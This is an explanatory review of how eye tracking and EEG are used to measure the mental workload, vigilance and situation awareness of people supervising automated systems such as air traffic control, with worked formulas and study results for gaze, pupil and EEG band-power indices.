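# Using eye tracking and EEG to measure the cognitive load of people supervising automated systems

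## What does a supervisor of automation do, and why is the load hard to see?

People who supervise automated systems, such as air traffic controllers, pilots, control-room operators and drivers of partly automated cars, spend much of their working time watching. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know how hard these people are working mentally and whether they still follow what the system is doing. To find out, they commonly use eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG). An eye tracker uses cameras to record where a person looks, and usually also blinks and pupil size. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers calculate indices from these recordings and test whether they rise and fall with the person's mental load, because neither instrument measures mental work directly.

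An air traffic control experiment shows why it is useful to measure a supervisor's load. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), fourteen professional Italian controllers sat at a simulated radar screen. One of the two test scenarios was 45 minutes of traffic based on Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft. A program called an arrival manager set the landing order and automatically sent the commands to descend or slow down. The controllers were told to watch and to step in only for an emergency or a conflict (two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other), and the researchers included very few conflicts.

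Someone standing behind the man would have seen him looking at a screen and occasionally moving a mouse. He would have looked much the same whether he was working out if two arriving aircraft would still be far enough apart in four minutes or thinking about dinner.

Supervising automation, or supervisory control, means directing and watching a system that acts by itself, and stepping in when needed. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) argue in *Situation Awareness Prompts* that this is more than the old job with most of the work taken out. They list five basic tasks of an air traffic controller who handles traffic by hand: keeping a mental picture of the traffic, keeping it flowing in good order, finding and resolving conflicts, checking that pilots follow instructions, and coordinating with neighbouring sectors. When software takes over these tasks, the controller gains a sixth, monitoring the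 software, and usually remains responsible for overall safety.

Fully automated sectors still exist mostly in simulators, though operators are moving towards them. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system planned for the Maastricht control centre that will propose solutions to conflicts and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out without the controller. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an AI system in September 2026 to support controllers, who still make the final decisions.

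### Load, attention and awareness

People often use the terms in this research loosely. Task load is the demand set from outside. In the Munich scenario, every controller had the same task load of roughly 30 arrivals an hour on each of two runways, plus departures. Cognitive load, or workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the task takes up, and it can differ between two controllers watching identical traffic. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed several hundred publications and found no universally accepted definition of workload.

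Task load and cognitive load need to be distinguished because the second does not simply follow the first. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, cites work from 1971 in which controllers met an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers can also drop minor tasks or put aircraft into holding patterns, which changes the task load itself. Cognitive load can also depend on how busy the preceding period was. In a NASA simulation described in *Workload and performance in air traffic control*, Edwards, Martin and colleagues had eight retired controllers work 90-minute runs in which traffic varied between about 12 and 21 aircraft. Reported workload was higher in the runs that began quiet than in those that began busy. The group was small, but the result suggests that an aircraft count alone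 is not a reliable measure of cognitive load.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. For the controller at the simulated screen, it means still being ready after forty minutes to notice the one arrival that has not slowed down as commanded. Older definitions stress detecting faint signals, but the National Research Council points out that modern displays have largely removed that difficulty. The remaining difficulty is noticing that something clearly visible is wrong. Fatigue is a gradual loss of capacity that can reduce vigilance and increase the load of any given task.

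Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, which researchers usually treat as three levels. At the first level, an air traffic controller sees an aircraft's call sign, speed and altitude. At the second, he understands that it is flying faster than the speed the arrival manager commanded. At the third, he foresees that it will catch up with the aircraft ahead before both reach the runway. A controller can have the first level without the other two. This limits what eye tracking can show, because a look at the right label is evidence mainly of the first level.

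Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so infrequent checking is not always complacent. A controller who looks at the landing sequence only every few minutes may be sensible if the arrival manager almost never errs and its errors develop slowly. He is complacent if he stops checking a function because it has worked faultlessly for half an hour, when its failure would leave him one minute to act.

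A supervisor is out of the loop when he has lost track of what the automation is doing and is slow to take over. If the arrival manager stops sending commands, a controller who is out of the loop must first find out which aircraft have already received instructions to slow down, while the aircraft keep flying. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) traces the condition to complacency and fading vigilance, and relates it to mind wandering, in which thoughts drift to matters unrelated to the task.

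### Too much load and too little

Overload is the familiar danger. Controllers have limited attention, and past some point they miss things or respond late. In 1991, a Boeing 737 landing at Los Angeles airport struck a commuter aircraft that was waiting on the runway to depart, and investigators named high workload among the contributing causes.

Underload, too little demand to keep a person engaged, has received less study, but incident records suggest it deserves more. The National Research Council describes a 1990 Canadian Aviation Safety Board analysis of 217 incidents. The board attributed 60 percent of the system errors to controllers' planning, judgment or attention, and most of the operational errors happened when traffic complexity was low. Another Canadian analysis found errors mainly at low to moderate workload, and American data showed a similar pattern.

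These figures are raw incident counts, not adjusted for the hours controllers spent in each kind of traffic. If most hours are quiet, most errors will fall in quiet hours even if quiet traffic is no more dangerous. Many of the low-load errors also happened late at night or early in the morning, when sleepiness could explain them instead. Still, the records are hard to reconcile with the idea that controllers are safe as long as they are not busy.

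Low task load doesn't always mean low cognitive load, because watching for something that almost never happens takes effort. In experiments by the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues, people rated even simple vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, at levels comparable with problem solving. The load seems to come from the watching itself rather than from fighting boredom. When Warm's group gave people at a simulated air traffic display advance notice of conflicts, the notice left them with less to do and should have bored them more, but their reported workload fell. Automating a task to relieve the operator may therefore add load, because somebody now has to monitor the automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this paradox in 1983.

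The same effort can also falter over time. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which university students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. They always noticed when an aircraft's altitude reading turned into a row of Xs, taking about nine seconds and hardly slowing over the session. But they had to compare labels to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and they missed about 4 percent of these cases in the first hour and 13 percent in the second. Their detection time for these cases rose from about 19 to 28 seconds.

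Performance seems to decline less in real operations than in studies of students who have nothing to do but watch. A study of 16 experienced air-defence operators at their own consoles found a slowdown only for the harder kind of radar track, only for one size of sector, and only on the night shift. In an analysis of 265 irregularities at Canadian centres, about 40 percent occurred in the controller's first half hour at the position. The decline is real, but it can't be inferred from time on duty alone, so whether a particular supervisor is fading at a particular moment has to be measured.

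Counting a supervisor's visible actions is not enough to measure their cognitive load. In one large study, observers watched air traffic controllers on 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York and rated how busy they looked. The ratings were related to peak traffic counts but not to more elaborate calculations of the load the airspace imposed. Counts of keystrokes and radio calls have the same weakness, because a controller may decide between two ways of resolving a conflict without pressing a key or making a call.

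### What the older measures miss

The most widely used alternative is to ask. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight, so the overall score is

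overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where r is the rating on a scale and w its weight. The weights add up to 15. A scale that wins all five of its comparisons therefore makes up a third of the score. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings.

The score is easy to obtain, and it records how the work felt, which no sensor can. Its weakness for supervisors is timing. The controllers in the Munich simulation filled in the questionnaire after each 45-minute scenario, so each scenario yielded one number. A controller who spent 40 minutes half attending and five minutes alarmed would have to combine the two from memory, and nobody could tell from the score when he became alarmed. More frequent ratings help with this, and Edwards and colleagues took a brief one every three minutes. But rating workload that often gives the supervisor an extra recurring task,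 which in a quiet session may be the most active part of the work.

Researchers can test an operator's awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The researcher freezes a simulation, blanks the screens, asks the operator about the simulation's state, and compares the answers with what was really happening. This is much better than asking people how aware they feel, because someone who has missed an aircraft does not know that he has missed it. However, the technique cannot be used with live traffic, and each freeze samples only a single moment. Operators who expect questions also have more reason to study the display than they would on an ordinary shift.

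Questions meant to measure a supervisor's state can also change it, enough that researchers use them for that purpose. Di Flumeri and colleagues asked their controllers two questions early in a calibration run, including "How many aircraft are under your control?", to raise vigilance, then left them alone so that it would fall. Kim and colleagues built a tool that asked a supervisor a yes-or-no question about the traffic every 100 seconds, with 30 seconds to answer, purely to keep the person engaged. Eight staff and students used it while watching a fully automated sector, until the automation failed and they had to take over. The peak in their reported workload at takeover was smaller after questions about understanding and prediction than after easier ones, though they did not clearly control the traffic any better. Every participant got one kind of question or the other, so the experiment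 does not show what would have happened without questions, but it suggests that the content of a question affects how people cope minutes later.

Another approach is to add a second task and measure how well the person does it. The operator might have to press a button whenever a tone sounds, for example. If the main task takes up most of the operator's capacity, the responses will be late or missing. This works only if both tasks draw on the same capacity, which is not guaranteed. A controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but can hardly talk while listening to a colleague, so an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still respond well to tones and seem to have plenty of spare capacity. A second task can also change a supervisor's state by relieving boredom. Kim and colleagues built a tool for that purpose, and they describe it as a secondary task.

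The remaining option is to measure performance on the job itself. Researchers can measure a manual controller's performance continuously, from commands given and delays incurred. A supervisor does little that can be measured until something goes wrong, and by then it is too late for the measurement to help prevent the failure. Researchers can add artificial events for the supervisor to respond to, as the air-defence study did by mixing simulated tracks with live ones, but each added event makes the job a little less like the quiet one they want to study.

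Even where performance data exist, they can stay level while the person's state changes. In the NASA simulation, workload could rise without any visible change in how well controllers managed the traffic. Presumably they were working harder to get the same result, which leaves less capacity for an emergency. Something similar can happen when workload is low. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its changes followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Of the changes they answered, the volunteers judged about 90 percent correctly however long they had waited, but they answered more slowly after longer waits, which a log of right and wrong answers would not show. The task required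 a response every half minute or so, far more often than a well-functioning arrival manager would.

A lapse of vigilance leaves no trace in the logs or radio recordings, as Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) note in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of 34 studies. After an incident, investigators can establish what happened to the aircraft, but not where the controller's attention was in the seconds before it.

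Eye tracking and EEG could record exactly those seconds. In the Munich simulation, an infrared tracker on the desk sampled the controller's gaze 60 times a second, and 15 electrodes sampled his brain activity 256 times a second, throughout scenarios in which he might hardly touch the mouse. Collecting the data did not require stopping the traffic, questioning him or waiting for a failure. But a gaze position or a voltage is much less direct evidence of overload than a questionnaire answer, so any conclusion about his load depends on the steps used to infer it from the data.

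## What does an eye tracker record, and how does it become a measure of load?

The tracker on the desk in the Munich simulation filmed the controller's eyes. Software calculated everything else, from the point on the screen where he was looking to any index of his load. Each step in that calculation adds some error or depends on a setting that a researcher chose.

### From infrared light to a gaze point

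Nearly all eye trackers now work by video. A lamp shines invisible infrared light on the eye and produces a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface. A camera films the eye, and software finds the reflection and the centre of the pupil in each picture. The software works from the offset between the two, which changes when the eye turns. *Eye-tracking control of an adjustable electric bed* explains that the method tolerates some head movement because the pupil and the reflection move together when the head shifts.

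The offset alone does not give a place on the screen, because people do not look exactly where their pupils point, and the difference varies from person to person. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, calibration. The person looks at up to 13 targets in known positions, and the software works out how to convert that person's offsets into screen positions. The person then looks at new targets, and the accuracy is the average distance between these targets and the calculated gaze points.

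Most commercial screen-based trackers are accurate to about half a degree of visual angle, the angle a distance spans when seen from the eye. That is about 6 millimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away. *Eye tracker calibration* gives manufacturers' figures for 15 trackers, which range from 0.3 to 0.75 degrees, and warns that a laboratory may not match them. Accuracy can also get worse during a session. When the pupil changes size, its centre shifts slightly in the picture, and the calculated gaze point can move by up to several degrees even though the eye has not turned. Nyström and colleagues therefore advise calibrating in the same light as the recording. This matters in a control room where somebody dims the lights for the night shift.

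Eye trackers take 30 to 2,000 measurements a second. The Munich tracker took 60 a second, or one every 17 milliseconds. The eye normally rests on a spot for more than 100 milliseconds, so this rate gives about six measurements even in a short look. The jump to the next spot takes only 30 to 80 milliseconds, and measuring its speed requires at least 200 to 300 measurements a second. The pupil changes slowly enough for a cheap tracker to follow it.

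### How small an area can a researcher use?

To connect gaze points with what is on the display, researchers mark out areas of interest and count the looks that fall in each. The tracker's error limits how small these areas can be. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common recommendation of at least 1 to 1.5 degrees, or 11 to 17 millimetres when viewed from 65 centimetres. If the tracker is off by half a degree, a circle one degree across is just large enough to contain a look aimed at its centre.

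Orquin and Holmqvist had earlier calculated a much stricter minimum of 3.2 degrees for an area to catch 80 percent of the looks aimed at it. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. Orquin and Holmqvist assumed that people look evenly all over an object, when they mostly look near its middle. They also treated the jitter of single measurements as if it displaced whole looks, although averaging several measurements removes most of that jitter.

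Their case is convincing for objects with empty space around them, but a busy radar screen has little. Suppose the altitude and the speed in an aircraft's label are 4 millimetres apart. A tracker that is 6 millimetres off cannot show which of them the controller read, and enlarging the areas does not help, because they would overlap. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022), in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, simulated gaze at targets on a face and found that accuracy and area size together determine how many looks an analysis wrongly counts in an area and how many it misses. A researcher studying controllers may have to use areas that cover whole labels or whole windows. The labels also move, so the areas have to move with them.

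### Grouping gaze points into fixations

An eye tracker taking 60 measurements a second records 162,000 gaze points in a 45-minute scenario. Software groups these points into fixations, when the gaze rests briefly on one spot, and saccades, when it jumps to another. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* (Birawo and Kasprowski, 2022) describes the two classic rules for this grouping.

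One rule uses the spread of the points. The software takes a run of consecutive points and calculates

D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y),

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions. If D stays below a limit, usually 0.5 to 1 degree, for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, the run is a fixation. The software keeps adding points until D exceeds the limit, then starts a new run. The other rule uses speed: wherever the gaze moves faster than a set limit, the points belong to a saccade, and the rest belong to fixations.

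The choice of limit greatly affects how points are classified. Birawo and Kasprowski ran the spread rule on recordings of people looking at pictures and compared the results with an expert's manual labels. With a limit of 1 pixel, the rule correctly classed only 39 percent of the points that the expert had labelled as fixation. With 7 pixels, it correctly classed 99 percent of them but missed more of the saccades. At 3.5 pixels, the best compromise, the expert had labelled only about half of the points that the rule classed as saccade the same way.

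Changing the spread limit can reverse a finding. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes work by Shic and colleagues in which people looked at faces and at blocks of colour. The average fixation was longer on faces when the limit was below 3 degrees, but longer on the blocks when it was above 3 degrees. This is an extreme case, because 3 degrees is more than researchers recommend for adults. However, many papers on workload report fixation durations without showing that their results hold under a different limit.

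The choice of rule also matters. Nir and Deouell (2026), in *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, ran the two classic rules and five later ones on the same recordings and found significant differences in how well they matched human labels. Their test used still pictures, but an operator who follows a moving vehicle on a drone's video feed makes a third kind of movement, smooth pursuit, in which the eye glides along with its target. The speed rule may class a slow glide as one long fixation, while the spread rule splits it into several short ones.

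### Measures of where the eyes go

Fixation duration is the average length of a fixation. Researchers usually expect it to rise under load, because harder information takes longer to work out. Time pressure can shorten it, since a supervisor with too many aircraft to check may look at each one only briefly. An eye tracker also records a blank stare as a long fixation.

Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in an area of interest, often given as a share of the session. It should rise for the display that causes the load and fall for the others, so it is better for locating a demand than for measuring its size. It also records only where the eyes pointed, not what the person took in.

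Gaze entropy summarises how evenly a person spreads looks over all the areas. If pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

The entropy is in bits. Suppose a controller divides his looks equally among four areas: the radar picture, the landing sequence, the flight list and the weather. Each share is 0.25, and log₂ 0.25 is −2, so each area contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The total is 2 bits, the highest possible value for four areas. If he gives 0.7 of his looks to the radar picture and 0.1 to each of the others, the radar picture contributes about 0.36 bits and the others about 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36 bits. If he looks only at the radar picture, the entropy is zero.

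This version, stationary entropy, ignores the order of the looks. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the present one:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that a look at area i leads to a look at area j. A controller who goes round the four areas in the same order every time has a stationary entropy of 2 bits and a transition entropy of zero, because each look completely determines the next. If he picked any of the other three areas at random each time, his transition entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

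Whether entropy rises or falls under load depends on the kind of load. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, analysed recordings of 39 students who did three tasks at once for 20 minutes at a time. They kept a drifting target in place with a joystick, watched four gauges with the help of an alarm that was right 70 percent of the time, and retuned a radio when they heard a message. When the target drifted faster, average transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19, as the students' eyes stayed on the joystick task. It was higher for students who received 16 radio messages than for those who received four (0.22 against 0.19). Stationary entropy changed in the same directions. Faster drift and more messages both made the work harder, so a researcher who saw only that entropy had fallen could not tell whether a supervisor had become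 more absorbed in one task or had fewer interruptions.

Estimating entropy also requires enough data. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* warns that estimates become unstable when there are many areas, because some transitions never occur in the recording. Four areas allow 12 transitions between areas, but 20 allow 380. The eye moves three to five times a second, so a minute of recording contains at most about 300 moves, too few to include all 380 transitions.

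The nearest neighbour index measures how fixations are spread over a surface, without using areas of interest. The software finds the distance from each fixation to the closest other fixation and averages these distances. It then divides the average by the value expected for the same number of randomly placed fixations, which is ½√(A/N) for N fixations on a surface of area A. Sixty fixations scattered at random over a screen of 1,500 square centimetres would on average lie 2.5 centimetres from their nearest neighbours. If the measured average is 1.5 centimetres, the index is 0.6. Values below 1 mean that the fixations cluster, and values above 1 mean that they are more evenly spaced than random fixations would be.

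The index has the same ambiguity as entropy. Researchers who use it to measure workload often expect it to rise, because they think a person under pressure searches more widely and less systematically. But a single absorbing problem should draw fixations closer together, as the faster target did in the students' experiment. Unlike entropy, the index doesn't require the researcher to draw areas of interest.

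### Blinks

People blink about 20 times a minute, for 150 to 400 milliseconds each time. The tracker loses the pupil during a blink, so blinks alone can remove up to about a tenth of a recording. Blinks may also help measure load. A blink interrupts vision, so people tend to put it off while watching something important, and the blink rate should fall when visual demand is high. Purely mental demand does not necessarily lower the rate, and tiredness tends to raise it.

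In *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, Marquart and de Winter (2015) counted blinks while people multiplied numbers in their heads. People blinked about 13, 13 and 16 times a minute during the easy, medium and hard problems, and the differences were not statistically significant. They blinked mostly when there was nothing to read, such as just after a number disappeared. The researchers had asked them to blink as little as possible, so this is a weak test of the natural rate, but the timing fits the idea that blinking depends more on what the eyes have to do than on how hard the person is thinking.

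### The pupil and mental effort

Pupil diameter is the eye measure most directly linked to mental effort. One muscle in the iris narrows the pupil and another widens it, both outside conscious control. In 1966 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty had people listen to a string of digits at one per second, wait two seconds and repeat them at the same pace. People's pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed with each digit they repeated. Longer strings produced wider pupils. Pupil diameter thus tracked the load on memory within seconds, even while people were only listening.

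In the 1960s, experimenters filmed the eye at one or two frames a second and measured the pupil by hand. Marquart and de Winter repeated two later experiments on mental arithmetic with a desk-mounted tracker that took 120 measurements a second. Thirty people, nearly all students, each did 45 multiplications in three sets, ranging in difficulty from about 7 × 14 to about 14 × 18. The two numbers appeared one after the other, and the person then had ten seconds to calculate. A double X appeared whenever no number was showing, to keep the brightness of the screen nearly constant. The researchers subtracted from each reading the average pupil diameter in the 0.4 seconds before the first number appeared.

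Nine seconds into the calculation, the pupil was on average 0.14 millimetres wider than this baseline in the hard set and 0.19 millimetres narrower in the easy set. To compare the pupil with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the researchers took the average difference between the sets on each measure and divided it by how much that difference varied from person to person. The result was 1.95 for the pupil and 1.91 for the questionnaire. By this measure, pupil width distinguished easy from hard sums about as well as the questionnaire did.

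The pupil measure was less effective at detecting smaller differences. Between the easy and medium sets, it scored 0.50 at its best moment, compared with 0.86 for the questionnaire. It was also a poor way to compare people. Participants with larger pupil responses did not reliably report higher workload, and the correlations, averaged over the three sets, were between 0.01 and 0.33. A change in one person's pupil can therefore show that their load has changed, but a wider pupil in one controller than in another is not good evidence that the first is working harder.

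Subtracting a baseline can hide sustained load in supervisors. In the hard set, the pupil was already wider just before the second number appeared (3.87 millimetres, against 3.75 in the easy set), probably because it had not fully recovered from the previous problem. Subtracting a baseline removes such lasting differences, which is useful in an experiment made up of short trials, but a controller's shift has no trials. If a controller has been under strain for twenty minutes, a baseline taken from the last minute already reflects the strain, and subtracting it hides the effect the researcher wants to measure.

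### Separating effort from light

A demanding mental task widens the pupil by up to 0.5 millimetres, while changes in light can alter it by about 6 millimetres, so even a small change in lighting can outweigh the effect of the task. A controller's pupils may therefore narrow when he glances from a dark radar picture to a bright flight list, even if his work is becoming harder. Fatigue also narrows the pupil, and anxiety can widen it.

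The simplest remedy is to keep the light constant, as Marquart and de Winter tried to do with the double X. They also asked participants to keep looking at the centre of the screen, which no supervisor could do for a whole shift. In 1977 the psychologist Michel Janisse suggested correcting the pupil reading for the brightness of the spot the person is looking at. Modern trackers make this feasible because they record gaze and pupil size together, but brightness affects the pupil much more than load does, so even a small error in the correction could hide the effect of load.

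The viewing angle also distorts the measurement of pupil size. When a person looks towards a corner of the screen, the pupil is at an angle to the camera and appears as a narrower ellipse. Some software therefore measures the ellipse's longest axis.

Sandra Marshall's patented Index of Cognitive Activity reflects how often small, rapid changes in pupil size occur, on the assumption that effort produces them while light mainly causes slower and larger ones. It uses wavelet analysis, which splits a signal into slower and faster changes while keeping track of when they happened. In driving simulations, the index has risen when drivers had to change lanes or do a second task. But the details of the calculation are not public, so outside researchers cannot check them.

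The index has a poor record of distinguishing smaller differences in load. In *Optimizing the usage of pupillary based indicators for cognitive workload*, Fehringer (2021) gave 55 students puzzles with rotated cubes at six levels of difficulty. Correct answers fell from 95 percent at the easiest level to 43 percent at the hardest. The index, averaged over both eyes, was higher during the easiest puzzles than when the students looked at crosses beforehand, but it did not rise from one level to the next. It was also higher when they looked at crosses again after the test than it had been the first time, which Fehringer thinks may be an effect of fatigue. A supervisor's index could rise for the same reason late in a quiet shift. The difference between the two eyes' readings worked somewhat better, since it distinguished the second level from the third.

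An open imitation, the Index of Pupillary Activity (IPA), appeared in 2018. Two years later some of the same researchers found it wanting and proposed a successor, the Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity (LHIPA). It divides the slower changes in the pupil by the faster ones, counts the peaks in the result that stay below a threshold, and divides the count by the length of the recording. It should fall as load rises. Duchowski, Krejtz and colleagues (2020), in *The Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity*, tested both indices in three experiments:

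| Experiment | People | IPA | LHIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting back in 17s, counting forward in 2s, or no task | 13 | Rose from 0.19 to 0.23 in the hard task | Fell from 3.85 with no task to 3.45 in the hard task |
| Remembering whether a letter matched the one shown one or two places earlier | 18 | Fell from 0.52 at rest to 0.43, against expectation | Fell from 17.10 at rest to 8.44 |
| Memorising easy or hard sentences and typing them by gaze | 18 | Fell from 0.16 to 0.13 in hard trials, against expectation | Fell from 2.07 to 1.37 in hard trials |

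The IPA changed as expected only when people looked at the centre of the screen. In the letter task, it also changed with the letter's position, and it differed more between the bottom left corner and the centre than between task and rest. The LHIPA changed in the expected direction every time. However, it did not distinguish between the two letter tasks, although people answered 91 percent correctly in one and 80 percent in the other.

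The index fell by almost exactly half in the letter task, but a difference in recording length could explain the whole fall. The resting recordings lasted 30 seconds and the task recordings two minutes, and the formula's slower band depends on the length of the recording. For n measurements, the band is at level ½ log₂ n, and each higher level has half as many values per second. A recording four times as long therefore raises the level by one, which halves the number of values per second available for counting, whatever the person is doing.

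The typing experiment supports the same conclusion. Its trials varied in length, and when Duchowski and colleagues compared only the first 12 seconds of each, the index was 6.50 for easy sentences and 6.37 for hard ones. By their measure of effect size, task difficulty accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the index over whole trials, but only 1 percent over the first 12 seconds. They expected memory load to be highest in those seconds, so the effect should not have nearly vanished. It remained statistically significant, but an effect this small would be hard to use for judging one person's load at one moment.

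The newer index also held up poorly under less controlled conditions. *What's on your mind?* (2022), a driving study with strongly varying light and free head movement, found the index's reliability "unacceptably low" for both eyes and left it out of the analysis. Heart rate in the same study did separate low load from higher load.

Researchers still use the older index, the IPA. *Not All Scaffolds Are Equal* (2026), a study of people finding errors in computer programs, uses it to measure cognitive load. The study treats a value far below a person's baseline for more than a minute as a sign that the person has disengaged. But in the typing experiment the IPA fell when the sentences became harder, so the same reading could come from a person who was working harder than before.

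## What does EEG record, and how does it become a measure of load?

Pupil size and blinks depend on muscles in the iris and eyelids, which respond to light and tiredness as well as to effort. EEG records a signal from closer to the mental work. An electrode on the scalp picks up small voltage changes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One nerve cell's signal is far too weak to detect there. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that the voltage reflects large groups of cells active in step. Even then, it is usually only a few tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt).

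The voltage reaches the scalp almost instantly, so the timing of EEG is as fine as the sampling rate allows, which is about one sample every 4 milliseconds at 256 samples a second. Location is much less certain. The skull conducts poorly and spreads the currents out, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area, and different groups of active cells can produce the same pattern on the scalp. The term "frontal theta" therefore gives the position of the electrode and only roughly the source of the activity. *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* (Ismail and Karwowski, 2020), a review of 143 studies, lists this uncertainty about location as one of EEG's three main drawbacks, along with interference from outside the brain and a long set-up time.

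Most laboratories place electrodes by the international 10–20 system. The researcher measures the head from the bridge of the nose to the bump at the back of the skull, and from ear to ear, then places electrodes at intervals of 10 or 20 percent of those distances. In an electrode's name, letters indicate the region (F for frontal, C for central, P for parietal, towards the back of the head), odd numbers the left side, even numbers the right, and z the midline. Fz is on the midline above the forehead, Pz is further back on the midline, and P3 and P4 are to the left and right of Pz.

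A voltage is a difference between two points, so every recording needs a reference electrode, often placed on the bone behind the ears. Two laboratories that use different references will get different microvolt values from the same brain.

### From voltage to band power

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, processed EEG while twelve trainee controllers in Toulouse handled simulated traffic. The trainees wore nine electrodes, each sampled 256 times a second. A filter kept only frequencies between 1 and 30 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), which removed slow drifts caused by sweat or a shifting electrode and interference from the electricity supply at 50 Hz. Software then subtracted the effect of blinks and cut the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second.

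Controllers talk and move, which disturbs the recording. The software therefore rejected any window in which the voltage went beyond ±100 microvolts, jumped by more than 25 microvolts from one sample to the next, or trended steadily up or down.

For each remaining window, the software split the signal into regular waves of different frequencies and calculated the power of each wave, which is proportional to the square of its height. Theta power is the total power between 4 and 8 Hz, and alpha and beta power are the totals for their own frequency ranges.

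The length of the window limits how finely the software can separate frequencies. The smallest frequency step, in hertz, is one divided by the window's length in seconds, so a two-second window gives steps of 0.5 Hz. A quarter-second window would give steps of 4 Hz, as wide as the whole theta band.

The borders between the bands are conventions, and they vary. *AttentivU*, a paper on a feedback device for learners, puts alpha at 7–11 Hz and beta at 11–20 Hz, so a 12 Hz wave is beta there, though most researchers would call it alpha. People also differ in the frequency at which their alpha activity peaks. Aricò and colleagues found this peak for each trainee and set the bands around it.

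Raw power is a poor basis for comparing people, because it also depends on the thickness of the skull and the contact between electrode and skin. Many researchers therefore record a period of rest and express later readings as a change from it:

change = 100 × (P_task − P_rest) / P_rest percent.

Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020), in *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, recorded a minute of rest before people guided a simulated drone, half of it with eyes closed and half with eyes open. Alpha power is higher when the eyes are closed, so the measured effect of the work depends on which half serves as the baseline. If a person's alpha power were 24 with eyes closed, 12 with eyes open and 6 at work (invented numbers), the work would have lowered it by 75 percent from the eyes-closed baseline or 50 percent from the eyes-open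 one. The eyes-open baseline is the fairer comparison for someone watching a screen.

The last step is smoothing, because readings from single windows fluctuate. Aricò and colleagues averaged them over 30 seconds, a length they chose with air traffic control experts. The index controlled what the trainees saw, so the period had to be short enough to follow the traffic but long enough to keep the display from switching back and forth. Averaging loses most of the fine timing. A five-second burst of load moves a 30-second average by only a sixth of the burst's height.

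### Why blinks are a special danger

The front of the eye carries a positive charge relative to the back, so a moving eyelid produces a voltage that spreads over the forehead. *Blink-Related Oscillations Provide Naturalistic Assessments of Brain Function and Cognitive Workload* (Page, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a blink peak of more than 250 microvolts, several times the size of ordinary brain activity. The peak was strongest at the front of the head, where researchers measure theta. Because a blink lasts only a fraction of a second, it adds power mainly at a few cycles per second, partly in the theta band.

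This matters more because blink rate changes with task difficulty. The recordings came from eight people who each spent 15 sessions on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer test that combines several cockpit-like tasks. They blinked 19.4 times a minute at low difficulty, 16.0 at medium and 11.9 at high. If a researcher left the blinks in, the hard condition would contain less blink power, and measured theta could fall even while the brain's own theta rose.

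Listening tasks can cause the opposite error. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* cites an experiment in which drivers blinked more often when given an extra auditory task. The extra blinks would then make uncleaned theta rise with load. This error is harder to catch because researchers expect that rise.

Researchers commonly remove blinks from EEG in one of two ways. Aricò and colleagues recorded blinks with Fpz, an electrode in the middle of the forehead. Their software calculated in advance how strongly a blink at Fpz showed up at each other electrode, then subtracted that share from the other electrode's signal. Because Fpz also picks up some brain activity, which the subtraction removes too, the software made the correction only when it detected a blink.

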